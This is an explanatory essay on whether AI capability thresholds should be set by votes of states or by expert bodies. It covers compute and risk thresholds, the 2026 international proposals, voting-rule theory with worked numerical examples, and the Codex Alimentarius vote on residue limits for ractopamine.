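# Setting AI capability thresholds by a vote of states or by expert bodies

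## What an AI capability threshold is and who sets one now

An AI capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a developer may not train or release an AI model, or may do so only under extra safeguards. Under a typical threshold, once a model can give an untrained person real help in acquiring a biological weapon, the developer must restrict access to the model or withhold it. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, set the first thresholds and still write most of them. Governments have wanted a role in setting them since at least 2024. In September 2026 the leaders of about twenty states urged the members of the United Nations to explore an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a threshold.

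Such an institution would need a way to decide where the limit lies. The decision could go to a member-state body, meaning a council, commission or assembly whose members speak and vote for governments, or to an expert body, meaning a committee whose members sit in a personal capacity because of what they know. The usual worry about a vote of states is politicisation, meaning that state interests would decide a technical limit in place of the evidence and an openly stated level of acceptable risk. With experts, the usual worry is that nobody has authorised them to say how much danger everyone else should live with. How serious either worry is depends on what a threshold contains.

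### Compute, capability and risk

The easiest limit to check is a compute threshold, which is set on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train falls into a class "with systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can forecast the figure before training begins. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Compute is a rough measure of a model's capability, which is itself only a proxy for harm.

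A capability threshold is a limit defined by what an AI model can do. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied specific safety measures to specific abilities, and by 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks. Together, the three frameworks covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. Staff run tests, known as model evaluations, and compare the results with the threshold. Even a good test can't fully measure how much damage an ability would lead to, because that also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

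A risk threshold closes that gap by specifying the likelihood and severity of harm that the decision-maker will accept. Older industries routinely use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues offered only a template: a system must not add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage.

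They advised using all three kinds of limit, each with a set role. Compute is a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Somebody then decides how much risk to tolerate. Analysts build a risk model of how an ability could lead to harm, and use it to work out the level of ability at which estimated harm would exceed the tolerated level. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, and everyday decisions rest mainly on it, because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating what will happen in the world. In their view, the tolerated risk should inform the capability threshold but not be its only basis.

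A calculation with invented figures shows the conversion and its weak point. Suppose a regulator will accept a model that adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and suppose 20 groups attempt one each year. For small probabilities, the added chance is roughly the number of groups times the increase in each group's odds of success. The model may therefore raise those odds by no more than 0.001/20, or 0.005 percentage points, and evaluators would look for the test result at which they expect the model to help that much. With 2 groups the permitted increase would be ten times larger, and with 200 it would be ten times smaller. The same tolerated risk can therefore give limits that differ by a factor of 100, depending on the number of groups, which analysts can do little more than guess.

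In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, expressed reservations about risk thresholds. They noted that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and, without guidance from regulators, may produce a very broad plausible range instead of a clear cutoff. They recommended generous margins of safety and "good, not perfect" thresholds. They also criticized capability thresholds because a list of dangerous abilities leaves out slow, cumulative harms such as large-scale discrimination.

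European practice partly follows the advice. In the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply with the AI Act, signatories agree to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and may add estimates of risk. Capability thresholds are now common, but explicit statements of how much risk is tolerable, which were supposed to come first, remain rare.

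### The estimate and the choice

That missing step matters because a threshold combines two kinds of judgement. Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of how much harm is likely at a given level. Risk management is the choice of how much risk to accept and what rule to adopt. Food regulators have built institutions around this distinction, which applies to any safety limit.

A rule based on the cybercrime template, with invented figures, could bar developers from releasing any model that raises the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $10 billion by more than 1 percentage point. How much a given model raises that chance is an empirical question. An analyst can get the answer wrong, and better data can correct it. The 1-point limit, however, is a value choice, because no experiment could show that a rise of 1 point is tolerable and a rise of 2 is not. That depends on how much people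 value the model's benefits and on who would bear the loss. The $10 billion figure is also a value choice, as is the decision to count money rather than, say, days of lost hospital care.

A capability threshold involves the same choice, but it is harder to see. Consider a rule that a developer may not release, without extra safeguards, any model able to break into a well-defended corporate network unaided. Engineers can test whether a model has this ability, but the decision to draw the line at well-defended networks rather than poorly defended ones must rest partly on a view about how much remaining risk is acceptable. If states voted on such a rule, a delegate who wanted it looser might doubt the risk estimate, accept the estimate but tolerate more risk, or want to protect a national company. The text of the limit would be the same in each case. An expert committee that recommended a limit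 without stating how much risk it tolerated would also cause confusion, because its value choice would look like a finding.

Koessler and colleagues listed three trade-offs that anyone setting a tolerated risk has to face: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in both. Assessing risk and managing it are distinct tasks, but uncertainty makes it hard to leave the first entirely to experts and the second entirely to politicians. An analyst who reports the cautious end of a range has already made a decision about caution, and the safety margins that Raman and colleagues favour are decisions of this sort.

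Koessler and colleagues, writing about companies, saw another advantage in fixing the tolerated risk in advance. A developer has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable after the fact, and a written limit makes that harder. They conceded that once the tolerance is fixed, the developer has an incentive to produce a low risk estimate instead. There is no reason to think governments are immune to this incentive, least of all a government whose leading developer has a model near the threshold. Koessler and colleagues considered regulators "the most legitimate actors" to choose the tolerance, and recommended that companies experiment in the meantime.

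### Who sets the limits in 2026

AI developers now set most capability thresholds. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them.

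The United States government has moved towards this arrangement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it was rescinded on 20 January 2025. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, which Donald Trump also signed. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical commentary, the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

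Most binding public limits are compute thresholds, and the best known is the European Union's 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to keep up with the state of the art. The European Parliament or the Council, where the member states sit, can block the change by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by another three. An objection from the Council requires a qualified majority, a set share of votes above one half. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission and can alert it to a model below the threshold that should still be labelled a "systemic risk", but the panel has no vote on the figure. The EU therefore already divides the decision, on a small scale, among experts, an executive and member states.

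California and New York have set compute thresholds by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and both place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer in California must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Companies therefore still set their own capability thresholds, even though the law sets the compute threshold. California's law also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This is only part of a risk threshold, because it specifies a severity but no numerical likelihood. Changing California's figures takes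 a new act of the legislature, although from 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year.

No intergovernmental body sets an AI capability threshold. In Seoul, 27 nations and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that governments and companies still had no shared risk limits when they met in Paris again about 21 months later.

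### The proposals of autumn 2026

Three initiatives within two months have nonetheless raised the question of how states would agree on a threshold. Norway and Finland led the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, leaders and ministers from 20 states, joined by the President of the European Commission, ask companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories at the launch on 21 September included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

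The wording is ambitious about what happens after a model crosses a threshold but vague about everything before that. The institution might set the thresholds as part of its standard-setting, or it might take them from elsewhere. It is also unclear what the states would do once convened. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the list had grown to 21 countries a day after the launch, but did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. That same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

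Singapore, which had signed the Call, went further at the UN General Assembly on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested exploring a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a broad treaty that lays down principles and creates institutions, like the UN climate convention. Specific limits can come later, so a dispute over a number would be settled by whatever decision rule the treaty had given its institutions. Balakrishnan pointed to the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency for setting common technical standards. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, and he insisted that a lasting arrangement must give all states a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. This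 matters for voting because one vote per state and a vote weighted by AI industry would give very different answers to the same proposal.

The third text, the Paris Declaration, came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November. Both governments and companies signed it, but the published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Japanese firm Sakana AI was no longer on the list. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification"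 among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy does not.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publishing non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and to sharing reports of serious incidents. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. None of these commitments sets a level of capability or risk. The binding standards mentioned in the text are those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each state still decides its own limits.

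The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, Stanciuc reported, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The United States and China were thus missing from both lists, and most of the companies that a threshold would bind are in those two countries. Their reasons seem to differ. In late September, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the American government sees no need for global controls, whereas China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework.

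None of the three initiatives specifies a voting rule. That is normal for declarations, and it may be wise to leave the rule out of an early draft. But an institution with the powers the Call describes would need a voting rule to set its first threshold. Whether adoption requires a simple majority, two thirds or the agreement of every state would affect which thresholds it could adopt.

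## How a voting rule turns national preferences into a limit

States that agree that a threshold is needed may still want very different ones, and the voting rule determines how much each state's preference counts. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, surveyed the main rules and found all of them unsatisfactory in some way. They attributed this less to great powers than to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that lets members decide efficiently and also protects each member's legitimate interests.

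### The main rules

Under a simple majority, a proposal passes with more than half of the votes. The UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* give each member one vote and require a simple majority on most questions. "Important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, need a two-thirds majority, the most common form of qualified majority.

Under consensus, a proposal passes without a vote if no state objects, so each state has a veto in practice. Payton (2010) observed that almost all international organisations have formal voting rules in their charters, yet many often decide by consensus. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, may vote on a standard, but only after efforts to reach consensus have failed. A state that expects to lose that vote therefore has less reason to hold out than it would in a body that never votes.

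Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend largely on its financial quota, and some decisions need 85% of the total vote. The United States has more than 15%, so it can block those decisions alone.

Under some treaties, an amendment takes effect unless enough states object. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, calls this tacit acceptance. IMO's *Conventions* explains that most technical amendments to the main ship-safety treaty take effect after a set period unless objections come from more than a third of the governments in the treaty, or from governments that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The previous version of the treaty required a set share of governments to accept each amendment, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received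 enough acceptances.

### A share of members or a share of votes

A two-thirds rule must specify whether it means two thirds of the votes cast or two thirds of all members. The General Assembly counts members "present and voting", which excludes those that abstain. If 100 of its 193 members vote yes or no, 67 yes votes are enough, whereas two thirds of the whole membership would be 129. Not voting therefore has no effect when the share is of votes cast, but it counts against a proposal when the share is of all members. Under tacit acceptance, where a proposal passes unless enough members object, not voting helps it pass.

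One treaty can use more than one base for its voting fractions. In the ship-safety treaty (text published by i-law), two thirds of the governments present and voting can change the waiting period for an amendment, but blocking the amendment takes a third of all the governments in the treaty.

The outcome of a vote also depends on the quorum, the number of members who must be present. Codex adopts standards by a majority of votes cast, and its quorum can be as low as a fifth of the membership, so little more than a tenth of its members could adopt a standard. For Codex to change its own rules, more than half of all its members must be present, and it once had to postpone such a change for lack of a quorum, according to FAO's *Amendments to the Procedural Manual*. Many states have no frontier AI developer and might abstain or stay away from a vote on an AI threshold, so the quorum and the treatment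 of abstentions could decide the result.

### Where a vote settles

Duncan Black's median voter theorem, published in 1948, shows that under certain conditions a majority vote settles at the median, the option that the middle voter prefers. The options must lie on a single scale, such as a number of FLOP. Each voter must have one favourite point on that scale and like options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Any voter can propose any option, and all voters choose between the options in pairs, voting for the one they prefer. With an odd number of voters, the median then beats every alternative.

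Suppose nine states are choosing a compute threshold above which nobody may train a model. They want ceilings of 10^23, 10^24, 10^24, 10^25, 10^25, 10^26, 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. Each prefers whichever option is nearest to its own on a log scale, where every tenfold step is the same distance. The fifth, or median, preference is 10^25. It wins the votes of the six states that want 10^25 or more against any lower ceiling, and of the five that want 10^25 or less against any higher one. Five votes are a majority, so a simple majority vote settles on 10^25.

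With the median, a state gains nothing by exaggerating. If the state that wants 10^28 asked for 10^35, the result would still be 10^25. If the states averaged their exponents instead, the same exaggeration would raise the ceiling from about 10^25.3 to 10^26.1. But the median is only what the middle state wants. It is a safe limit if that state judges the risk well and has a sensible view of how much of it to accept.

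Weighting votes can change the median. If the two states that want the highest ceilings get three votes each and the others get one each, the median vote belongs to a state that wants 10^26. If those two states get four votes each, they hold eight of the 15 votes, and the ceiling rises to 10^27.

Under a qualified majority, by contrast, the result depends on the limit already in force. Suppose six of the nine states must agree to any change. The sixth-lowest preference is 10^26, so six states will agree to lower a limit above 10^26 but not one at or below it. The sixth-highest preference is 10^25, so six states will agree to raise a limit only if it is below 10^25. Any existing limit from 10^25 to 10^26 therefore stays in place. Under consensus, the state that wants 10^23 blocks every increase from 10^23 or above, and the state that wants 10^28 blocks every reduction from 10^28 or below,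 so any limit from 10^23 to 10^28 stays in place.

| States that must agree | Existing limits that cannot change | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 10^25 only | 1 |
| 6 of 9 | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10 |
| 7 of 9 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 100 |
| 8 of 9 | 10^24 to 10^27 | 1,000 |
| 9 of 9 (consensus) | 10^23 to 10^28 | 100,000 |

Political scientists call such a range a gridlock interval. Keith Krehbiel used the idea to explain the United States Congress in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). According to Stanford GSB's summary of the book, the decisive vote in Congress is often the one needed to override a president's veto or end a filibuster, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the theory concludes that the width of the interval determines how much a legislature can do, and that moderate existing policies are hard to change.

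The interval also determines how strong new evidence must be before a safety limit changes. Suppose a limit of 10^25 is in force and new tests persuade all nine states to lower their preferred ceilings by a factor of ten. A simple majority would cut the limit to 10^24. If six states must agree, the limit would stay at 10^25, because only five would now want a lower one. Under consensus, the limit would not fall until the most permissive state had lowered its preference by a factor of more than 1,000. The same inertia protects a sound limit when a few governments change their minds for bad reasons. It offers no such protection before a first limit exists, because under consensus one state that prefers no limit can block the adoption of any limit.

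Abstentions can break the deadlock if the rule counts only votes cast. Suppose the limit is 10^26, and five of nine states support a proposal to cut it to 10^25 while four oppose it. The proposal fails if it needs the votes of six members. If it instead needs two thirds of votes cast, and the two opponents that want 10^26 abstain, it passes by five votes to two (71%), even though no state has changed its view of the right limit.

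### When a majority is likely to be right

The strongest argument for voting on questions of fact comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns whether voters are right, rather than what they want, as in the median voter theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* that it assumes there are two options, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

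With 11 independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If they vote as three blocs, none large enough to win alone, the vote combines only three judgements. The majority is then right when all three blocs are right (0.6^3 = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6^2 × 0.4 = 0.432), which happens about 65% of the time. If 11 independent voters are each right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that percentage.

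A qualified majority changes which mistakes are likely. Suppose the 11 voters are each right with probability 0.6, and eight must agree to change a limit. They would adopt a needed change about 30% of the time, compared with 75% under a simple majority. They would adopt a mistaken change only about 3% of the time, compared with 25%. That tradeoff could be good if the proposal would loosen a limit on a dangerous model and bad if it would tighten the limit.

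States seldom vote independently, and secret ballots and a ban on discussion would not change that, because voters who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. An encyclopedia entry also called *Jury Theorems* (2021) shows that the quality of shared evidence limits how accurate even a very large group can be. If the evidence points the right way 80% of the time and the wrong way otherwise, the majority cannot be right more than 80% of the time, however many vote. Delegates voting on an AI threshold would probably rely on the same few evaluations, some of them from the developers themselves.

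Following a leader causes a similar problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability f and otherwise judges independently. When the leader is wrong, a voter whose independent judgment is right with probability 0.6 votes correctly with probability 0.6 × (1 − f), which is below one half once f exceeds one sixth. If small states copied a powerful ally more often than that, a large assembly would usually make the wrong decision whenever the ally was wrong.

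The voters' competence is also doubtful, because a delegate with instructions to protect a national company may know the correct answer and vote against it. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention the reply that people who discover they do worse than chance can reverse their judgements, but this assumes that voters are trying to find the truth.

Jury theorems are hard to apply to thresholds because a threshold is partly a value choice. Some critics of these theorems argue that political choices have no truth for a majority to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann answer that whether there is such a truth depends partly on how the question is put. Condorcet's theorem could apply to how much risk a model adds, but perhaps not to how much risk to accept. A single vote on a finished threshold combines the two questions, so even a large majority is weak evidence about either.

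### How unrelated interests enter

Control of the agenda can matter as much as the votes. Suppose the nine states decide by simple majority, a limit of 10^28 is in force, and one state may make a single proposal that the others must accept or reject. If that state wants 10^23, it can get it, because the five states that want 10^25 or less all find 10^23 closer to their own preference than 10^28. If it wants 10^27, it can get that too, because eight states prefer 10^27 to 10^28. The same preferences and majority rule can therefore produce limits that differ by a factor of 10,000, depending on which state makes the proposal.

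When a proposal has more than one part, the order of votes can also decide the result. Suppose three equal groups of states must choose between a strict threshold, a loose threshold, and a strict threshold with an exemption for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The first group mainly opposes the exemption and ranks the options strict, loose, exemption. The second mainly opposes strictness and ranks them loose, exemption, strict. The third mainly wants a low limit but would like the exemption, and ranks them exemption, strict, loose. In pairwise votes, strict beats loose, loose beats exemption, and exemption beats strict, each by two groups to one. If the states first vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that majority rule is generally unstable in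 this way when policies vary along several dimensions.

Procedural rules limit this power but do not remove it. The UN General Assembly votes first on the amendment furthest in substance from the original proposal, and it normally votes on rival proposals in the order members submitted them. A member can also move to adjourn the debate, and the Assembly votes on that motion immediately after brief speeches.

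States can defeat a proposal by voting to delay it, without voting on its content. In April 2025, the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework for shipping, which combined a fuel standard with a price on greenhouse gas emissions. That October, states voted to adjourn the session that was due to adopt it. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) attributes the block to a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia. The session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, but Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that the IMO used that day for its regular committee meeting instead.

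The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. He argued that forcing one at the expense of unity could complicate putting the rules into practice later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Negotiations in April 2027 will start from a new text. The World Resources Institute, which criticised the delay, says in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that most countries backed the framework's core design and a handful thwarted progress. Without a vote on adoption, nobody can say whether the framework would have passed.

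Vote trading lets states' interests in unrelated subjects affect a limit. Eldar (2008), in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, distinguishes logrolling, in which states exchange votes on different issues, from vote-buying, in which a state offers some other benefit or threatens to withdraw one. Small states have a strong incentive to sell their votes, because equal voting gives them power over many matters they care little about. *International Vote Buying* (2013) describes vote-buying between states as legal and fairly routine, although domestic law would treat buying votes as bribery or election fraud.

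A single vote trade can change the limit. In the nine-state example, four states want a ceiling of at least 10^26, one short of a simple majority. If they promise a state that wants 10^25 their support on fishing quotas in return for its vote, the ceiling rises tenfold. The AI limit would then depend on how much one government values fishing quotas.

Eldar did not think such trades are always harmful. In what he called preference-decisions, states may legitimately pursue their own interests, and they can trade votes on matters they care little about for votes on matters they care about a lot. In judgment-decisions, states have a duty to consider the common good, and a trade can lead them to neglect it. Even then, a trade can help if it buys off a small minority blocking a good decision. Eldar conceded that the distinction is partly a matter of degree. Setting an AI threshold involves both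 kinds of decision. States may fairly bargain over how to share the burdens of caution, but if they bargain over the estimate of danger, the estimate becomes worthless.

Bloc voting can produce a similar distortion without any trade. In the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a regional organisation such as the European Union may cast as many votes as it has member states present, and those states then do not vote. The rule varies between treaties. KEI (2024) notes that the EU has only one vote in the assembly of the Marrakesh Treaty, a copyright agreement, because no EU member state ratified the treaty in its own name.

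Suppose the five states with the lowest preferences in the example form a bloc, agree on a position by majority vote among themselves, and then vote together. Their preferences are 10^23, 10^24, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^25, so the bloc's position is 10^24. Its five votes are a majority, so 10^24 becomes the limit even though six of the nine states wanted a higher one.

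## Food safety: experts propose a limit and states vote on it

In the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an expert committee proposes a numerical safety limit, and the member states decide whether to adopt it. They adopt dozens of standards a year by consensus and seldom vote. The best-known votes have been on limits for drugs that make farm animals grow faster.

One of these drugs is ractopamine, a feed additive made by Elanco that makes pigs and cattle leaner and heavier. Farmers give it in the last stage of an animal's life, so some of it is still in the meat at slaughter. A maximum residue limit is the highest concentration of such a drug that food may contain, usually in micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram) per kilogram. Experts first reviewed ractopamine in 1993, but states did not adopt a limit for it until 2012, when it passed by two votes.

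The experts sit on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA). The World Health Organization (WHO) selects the toxicologists, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) selects the scientists who evaluate residues (Lin 2013, *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science*).

### From a heart study to a daily intake

In 1993, JECFA found too little evidence to set a safe intake for ractopamine. By 2004 it had more animal studies and a trial in people. Ractopamine acts on the same receptors as adrenaline, so the main concern was its effect on the heart. According to JECFA's toxicology review in the IPCS INCHEM library of chemical safety documents, monkeys given the drug daily for a year showed no effect on heart rate at 125 µg per kilogram of body weight, but their hearts beat faster at higher doses.

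Eli Lilly, Elanco's parent company at the time, sponsored the trial in people. Researchers gave six healthy men a placebo and single doses of 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 milligrams, two days apart, and tracked 14 measures of heart function. At 15 milligrams, heart rate rose by about 20 beats a minute, and at 40 milligrams by about 50. One man left the trial after the 25-milligram dose because of effects on his heart. The men apparently did not respond to the 5-milligram dose, which is about 67 µg per kilogram for a man of 75 kilograms.

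Toxicologists divide a no-effect dose by a safety factor, which allows for people more sensitive than the volunteers and for gaps in the data. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. JECFA set the intake for ractopamine at up to 1 µg per kilogram of body weight, or 60 µg for a person of 60 kilograms. The dose that had no effect on the volunteers was 67 times higher. The United States uses 1.25 µg per kilogram, according to the text of the federal rule in PocketLaw's *§ 556.570 Ractopamine*, which leaves a margin of about 54. Nothing in the trial shows which margin is right, so the experts had already chosen how cautious to be before any state voted.

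The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food, rejected the trial as a basis for setting any daily intake. In 2009 EFSA's panel on animal feed found weaknesses in the data that would undermine any proposed residue limit. The abstract of its opinion, which Engormix reposted, gives the statistical reason. The panel looked for a dose at which the data could exclude a 10% change in one measure of the heartbeat, a 20% change in heart rate and a 40% change in the amount of blood pumped, but the lower confidence limit for that dose was zero. The panel also refused to cover the uncertainties with a larger safety factor, because its size would be more or less arbitrary.

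JECFA's review also contains wide margins of error. For the most uncertain of the three main measures, the 95% confidence interval for the no-effect dose ran from 35 to 156 µg per kilogram. The bottom of that range is about half the figure of 67, but still 35 times the acceptable daily intake. Both bodies reviewed the same trial but disagreed about whether six men were enough to support a number.

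### From a daily intake to a limit for meat

JECFA based its recommended limits on the residues found in treated animals, rather than dividing the 60 µg among the different parts of the animal. FAO's report of JECFA's residue evaluation pooled data from pigs that had eaten the maximum recommended dose and were slaughtered 12 hours after their last feed. Their kidneys contained 27.6 µg per kilogram on average, with a standard deviation of 22.1. Adding three standard deviations, so that almost all properly treated animals would comply, gives 93.9. JECFA then multiplied by 0.89 to convert the drug's salt form to ractopamine itself, which gives about 84, and recommended a limit of 90. The same steps for liver give about 32, and JECFA recommended a limit of 40. In muscle and fat, residues were close to 5 µg per kilogram, the lowest concentration that laboratories could measure reliably, and JECFA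 doubled that figure to get a limit of 10.

Finally, JECFA checked the limits against the acceptable daily intake. It assumed that a person eats 500 grams of meat, organs and fat every day, all containing as much ractopamine as the limits allow. The limits cover only unchanged ractopamine, so JECFA multiplied the liver figure by 5 and the kidney figure by 6 to include the substances the animal's body converts the drug into.

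| Food | Limit (µg/kg) | Eaten per day (kg) | Multiplier | Intake (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 10 | 0.30 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 40 | 0.10 | 5 | 20.0 |
| Kidney | 90 | 0.05 | 6 | 27.0 |
| Fat | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 50.5 |

The total is 84% of the 60 µg that JECFA considered acceptable. A residue limit of this kind is therefore the most residue that correctly treated meat should contain, and meat slightly above it is not necessarily dangerous.

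The table also shows that China, where people eat more organ meat, had a specific reason to object. Liver and kidney account for 47 of the 50.5 µg. Someone who ate 100 grams of kidney a day instead of 50 would take in 77.5 µg, well above the acceptable amount. That figure assumes the kidney contains residue at the limit every day, but the average in the pooled data was less than a third of the limit. In 2010 JECFA reviewed Chinese studies of three breeds of pig. According to a summary at the bookseller Schweitzer Online, it concluded that its limits were still compatible with the daily intake for muscle, liver, kidney and fat. Lung was the exception, and JECFA lacked data on how much of it people eat.

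### The eight steps to adoption

Lin describes the eight steps a Codex standard goes through. A member or a committee proposes the work (step 1), JECFA assesses the risk and recommends limits (step 2), and governments and other interested parties comment (step 3). A committee of government delegates and experts on veterinary drugs then reviews the draft and may amend it (step 4), and the Commission adopts it provisionally (step 5). After a second round of comments and committee review (steps 6 and 7), the Commission adopts, discards or suspends the standard (step 8).

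If consensus fails, a simple majority of votes cast is enough at steps 5 and 8. But skipping steps 6 and 7 without the committee's recommendation would take a two-thirds majority, as the Commission's chair, Steve Wearne, explained in Codex Alimentarius' *Conduct of discussions at CAC45* (2022), a letter to members before a contested session. The chair of a meeting also has considerable power, because Codex has no clear test for when a consensus exists. Lin thought this could turn the middle steps into a formality, in which members' objections matter little.

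States can also intervene before the scientists start. JECFA assesses the drugs on a priority list, and in 2012 the EU and others opposed adding another growth promoter, zilpaterol. If they had succeeded, there would have been no expert-proposed limit to vote on. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), they argued that a review would waste time and money because the EU would block consensus on any limit. FAO's legal counsel advised that Codex had always listed drugs that met its criteria, and the Commission put zilpaterol on the list.

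### Why states fight over a voluntary standard

No state has to apply a Codex standard. Until the mid-1990s, a government that disliked a standard usually announced that it would not follow it and let the others adopt it. Lin attributes the change in this practice to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its 1994 agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement. Under it, a national food rule that conforms to a Codex standard counts as necessary to protect health. A government with a stricter rule must justify it with scientific evidence and a risk assessment if another member challenges it.

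If a country bans pork containing any trace of ractopamine and Codex has set no limit, an exporting country that challenges the ban at the WTO has to argue for itself that the ban lacks a scientific basis. Once Codex has adopted a limit of 10 µg per kilogram, the exporter can cite it, and the importing country must explain why it needs zero. Lin describes Codex standards as mandatory in practice in WTO food disputes. This is a little too strong, because a country with an adequate risk assessment can keep a stricter rule, and a country that loses may prefer to accept trade penalties.

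The WTO does not examine how Codex reached its decision, so a limit adopted by a margin of two votes has the same legal effect as one that every state supported. Alemanno and Capodieci (2012), in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, doubted that two such limits could realistically carry equal weight. They expected the ractopamine vote to make WTO rulings against import bans more likely, but also to weaken the standard's legitimacy.

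### The exporters' case and the opponents' case

The United States, Canada, Brazil, Australia and other supporters of the ractopamine limit argued that JECFA had reviewed all the available data and confirmed its findings three times. They saw little point in having an expert committee if members could reject a limit without new evidence. After one attempt to adopt the limit failed, USTR (2011), the office of the US trade representative, complained that "non-scientific factors" had clouded the decision for a fourth year. The office added that many countries cannot afford their own assessments and rely on Codex limits to regulate imports. Some developing countries later made this argument about zilpaterol, including countries that did not permit the drug.

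The strongest supporters also had a commercial interest in selling meat, but that does not make their argument wrong. The point about poorer countries would hold even if no American farmer used the drug.

The EU, China, India, Russia and others opposed the limit for different reasons. Some disputed the evidence, as EFSA had, or wanted data on more organs. European governments banned growth promoters altogether and cited consumers who did not want them. China also argued that a standard without its and the EU's support would damage Codex's credibility, because together they accounted for about 70% of the world's pork production and more than 70% of its consumption. This argument has no bearing on whether the residues are safe, and accepting it would give the largest producers and consumers more influence than one vote per state allows.

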